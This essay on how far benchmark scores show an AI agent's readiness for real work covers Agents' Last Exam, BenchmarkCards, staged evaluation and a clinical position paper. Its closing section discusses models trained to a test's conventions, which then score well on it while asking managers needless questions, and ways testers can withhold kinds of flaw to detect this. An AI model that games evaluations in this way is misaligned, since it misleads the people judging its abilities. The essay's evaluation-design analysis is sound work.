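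Benchmarks of professional work are a compromise between a single trial and a large exam. Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,490 tasks, such as preparing a legal filing or designing a manufactured part, from more than 250 professionals in 55 industries. It gives no partial credit, so work with one serious omission fails. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports that the best system in July, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, completed 26.2% of the tasks. That result predates GPT-6 Astra and other newer models.

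These tasks resemble real jobs far more closely than multiple-choice questions do, and a buyer can use them to learn whether an agent can finish a piece of work. They don't isolate judgment, because a failure could also come from a misread instruction, a calculation error or trouble with software. An agent that gets each of 20 independent steps right 93.5% of the time would complete only 26% of such tasks, and a buyer couldn't tell from that figure whether the failures came from poor judgment or bad formatting. Adding a matching version of each task with the ambiguities resolved would help, but it would take a lot of expensive work.

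### How to use the scores

Raman and colleagues accept that every benchmark simplifies, and want its developers to write down how. They propose a *BenchmarkCard*, a short form that the developers fill in once. A buyer then compares each answer with the setting where they plan to use the model. A card for the refund exam might look like this.

| Question | Refund exam | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
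| Who wrote the examples? | Professional testers | Customers and colleagues wrote the emails |
| Do they include every necessary fact? | Yes | Often not |
| Is it one message or a conversation? | One message | The manager can answer questions |
| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | The manager decides |
| What does the score measure? | Share of correct sums | The customer's actual refund matters |

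What Raman and colleagues call *staged evaluation* starts with the card. After comparing the card with the shop, the buyer collects some real requests and measures how far the model's performance falls on them. If the fall is large, the buyer improves the system and tests it again. The buyer then lists the assumptions about people, such as that the manager will read and follow the reply, and ranks them by how much damage they could do if wrong. The buyer looks for existing evidence and runs a behavioral study or a randomized trial on the assumptions that matter most.

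Checks that take few resources thus come before those that take many. Raman and colleagues answer the objection about resources by noting that the early stages need only a few samples. A few samples are enough to detect large problems. With 50 real threads, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a sample that size is enough to detect a fall from 95% to 64% but not to choose between two similar models. For the same reason, a small sample that shows no fall doesn't prove that the exam matches the job.

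Nobody has yet tested whether BenchmarkCards lead to better decisions, and authors can document only the assumptions they are aware of. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for questions relevant to a described use. A buyer can use it to discover that a test of "programming" consists mostly of Python, or that model rankings change when questions on the same subject have a different format.

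Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) take a stricter view in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that hospitals should use benchmarks only to identify candidate models, never to justify deploying one. They point out that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought real benefits. To justify deployment, they want measures such as prospective studies, which follow a system in use from the start.

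These cases show that a high score isn't sufficient, but they also raise a problem with shortlisting by score. If models with modest scores sometimes help patients more, a hospital that shortlists this way may exclude the best one. The NOHARM results suggest, however, that scores are fairly safe for removing weak models, though much less so for choosing among strong ones.

The claim that benchmarks can *never* justify deployment is also too strong as a permanent rule. Drug regulators sometimes accept a substitute measure, such as blood pressure, after studies have linked it to patient outcomes. If several trials showed that users made better decisions when systems improved on a test of judgment, a hospital could reasonably rely on that test for a minor update to a system it had already tried out. No test discussed here has that evidence. An earlier version of *Position* made the milder, more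 defensible claim that benchmarks often reveal very little about readiness.

Developers still have good reason to use cheap tests, because a team that trains many versions of a model can't run a randomized trial on each and needs some sign of whether a change has helped. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports interviews with people who build and study AI systems. Participants found benchmarks useful for comparing a new method with an old one, but one remarked, "I've never seen someone launch or not launch" over a benchmark. *The Benchmark Ceiling* adds that human review of a model's work inside one company is expensive, and that the results don't easily carry over to another.

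This is a strong argument for cheap, shared tests of any kind, not just exams. Once written, the 100 refund threads would be as cheap to run as an exam of the same length. A developer could track both error rates after every round of training and see whether a gain in accuracy had come with more invented refunds. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) similarly recommends using benchmarks to diagnose strengths and weaknesses, and reporting the results separately instead of averaging them.

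### When developers train on a test of judgment

A test of judgment can end up measuring how much a model was trained for the test. Training on BullshitBench's public prompts may already explain part of the rise in its scores. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a general problem, because developers can train on any task precise enough for a benchmark.

Training a model on tests of judgment can still be worthwhile. In HiL-Bench, practice at asking for help carried over between the two types of task. But a model may instead learn the test's conventions, such as that any request in a certain style hides a flaw. It would then score well on the test but ask a manager needless questions about threads that were already clear.

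Keeping some questions secret can help show whether a model has memorized the published ones, but not whether it was trained on similar questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 prompts and withheld the rest. A model that had memorized the published prompts would do suspiciously better on them than on the secret ones. But a developer could write thousands of new prompts in the same style and train the model on them, which would improve its results on both sets.

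To detect that, testers need to hold back whole kinds of flaw. They might publish refund threads with missing dates but reserve those with a withdrawn policy, two customers of the same name or a price in the wrong currency. If training improved results only on missing dates, the model would have learned to look for dates. If the model also did better on the reserved flaws, without asking more needless questions on complete threads, its judgment would probably have improved. Developers would start training models on the reserved flaws once they learned about them, so testers would have to keep finding new ones. Mistakes like the invented phone number would be a good source.
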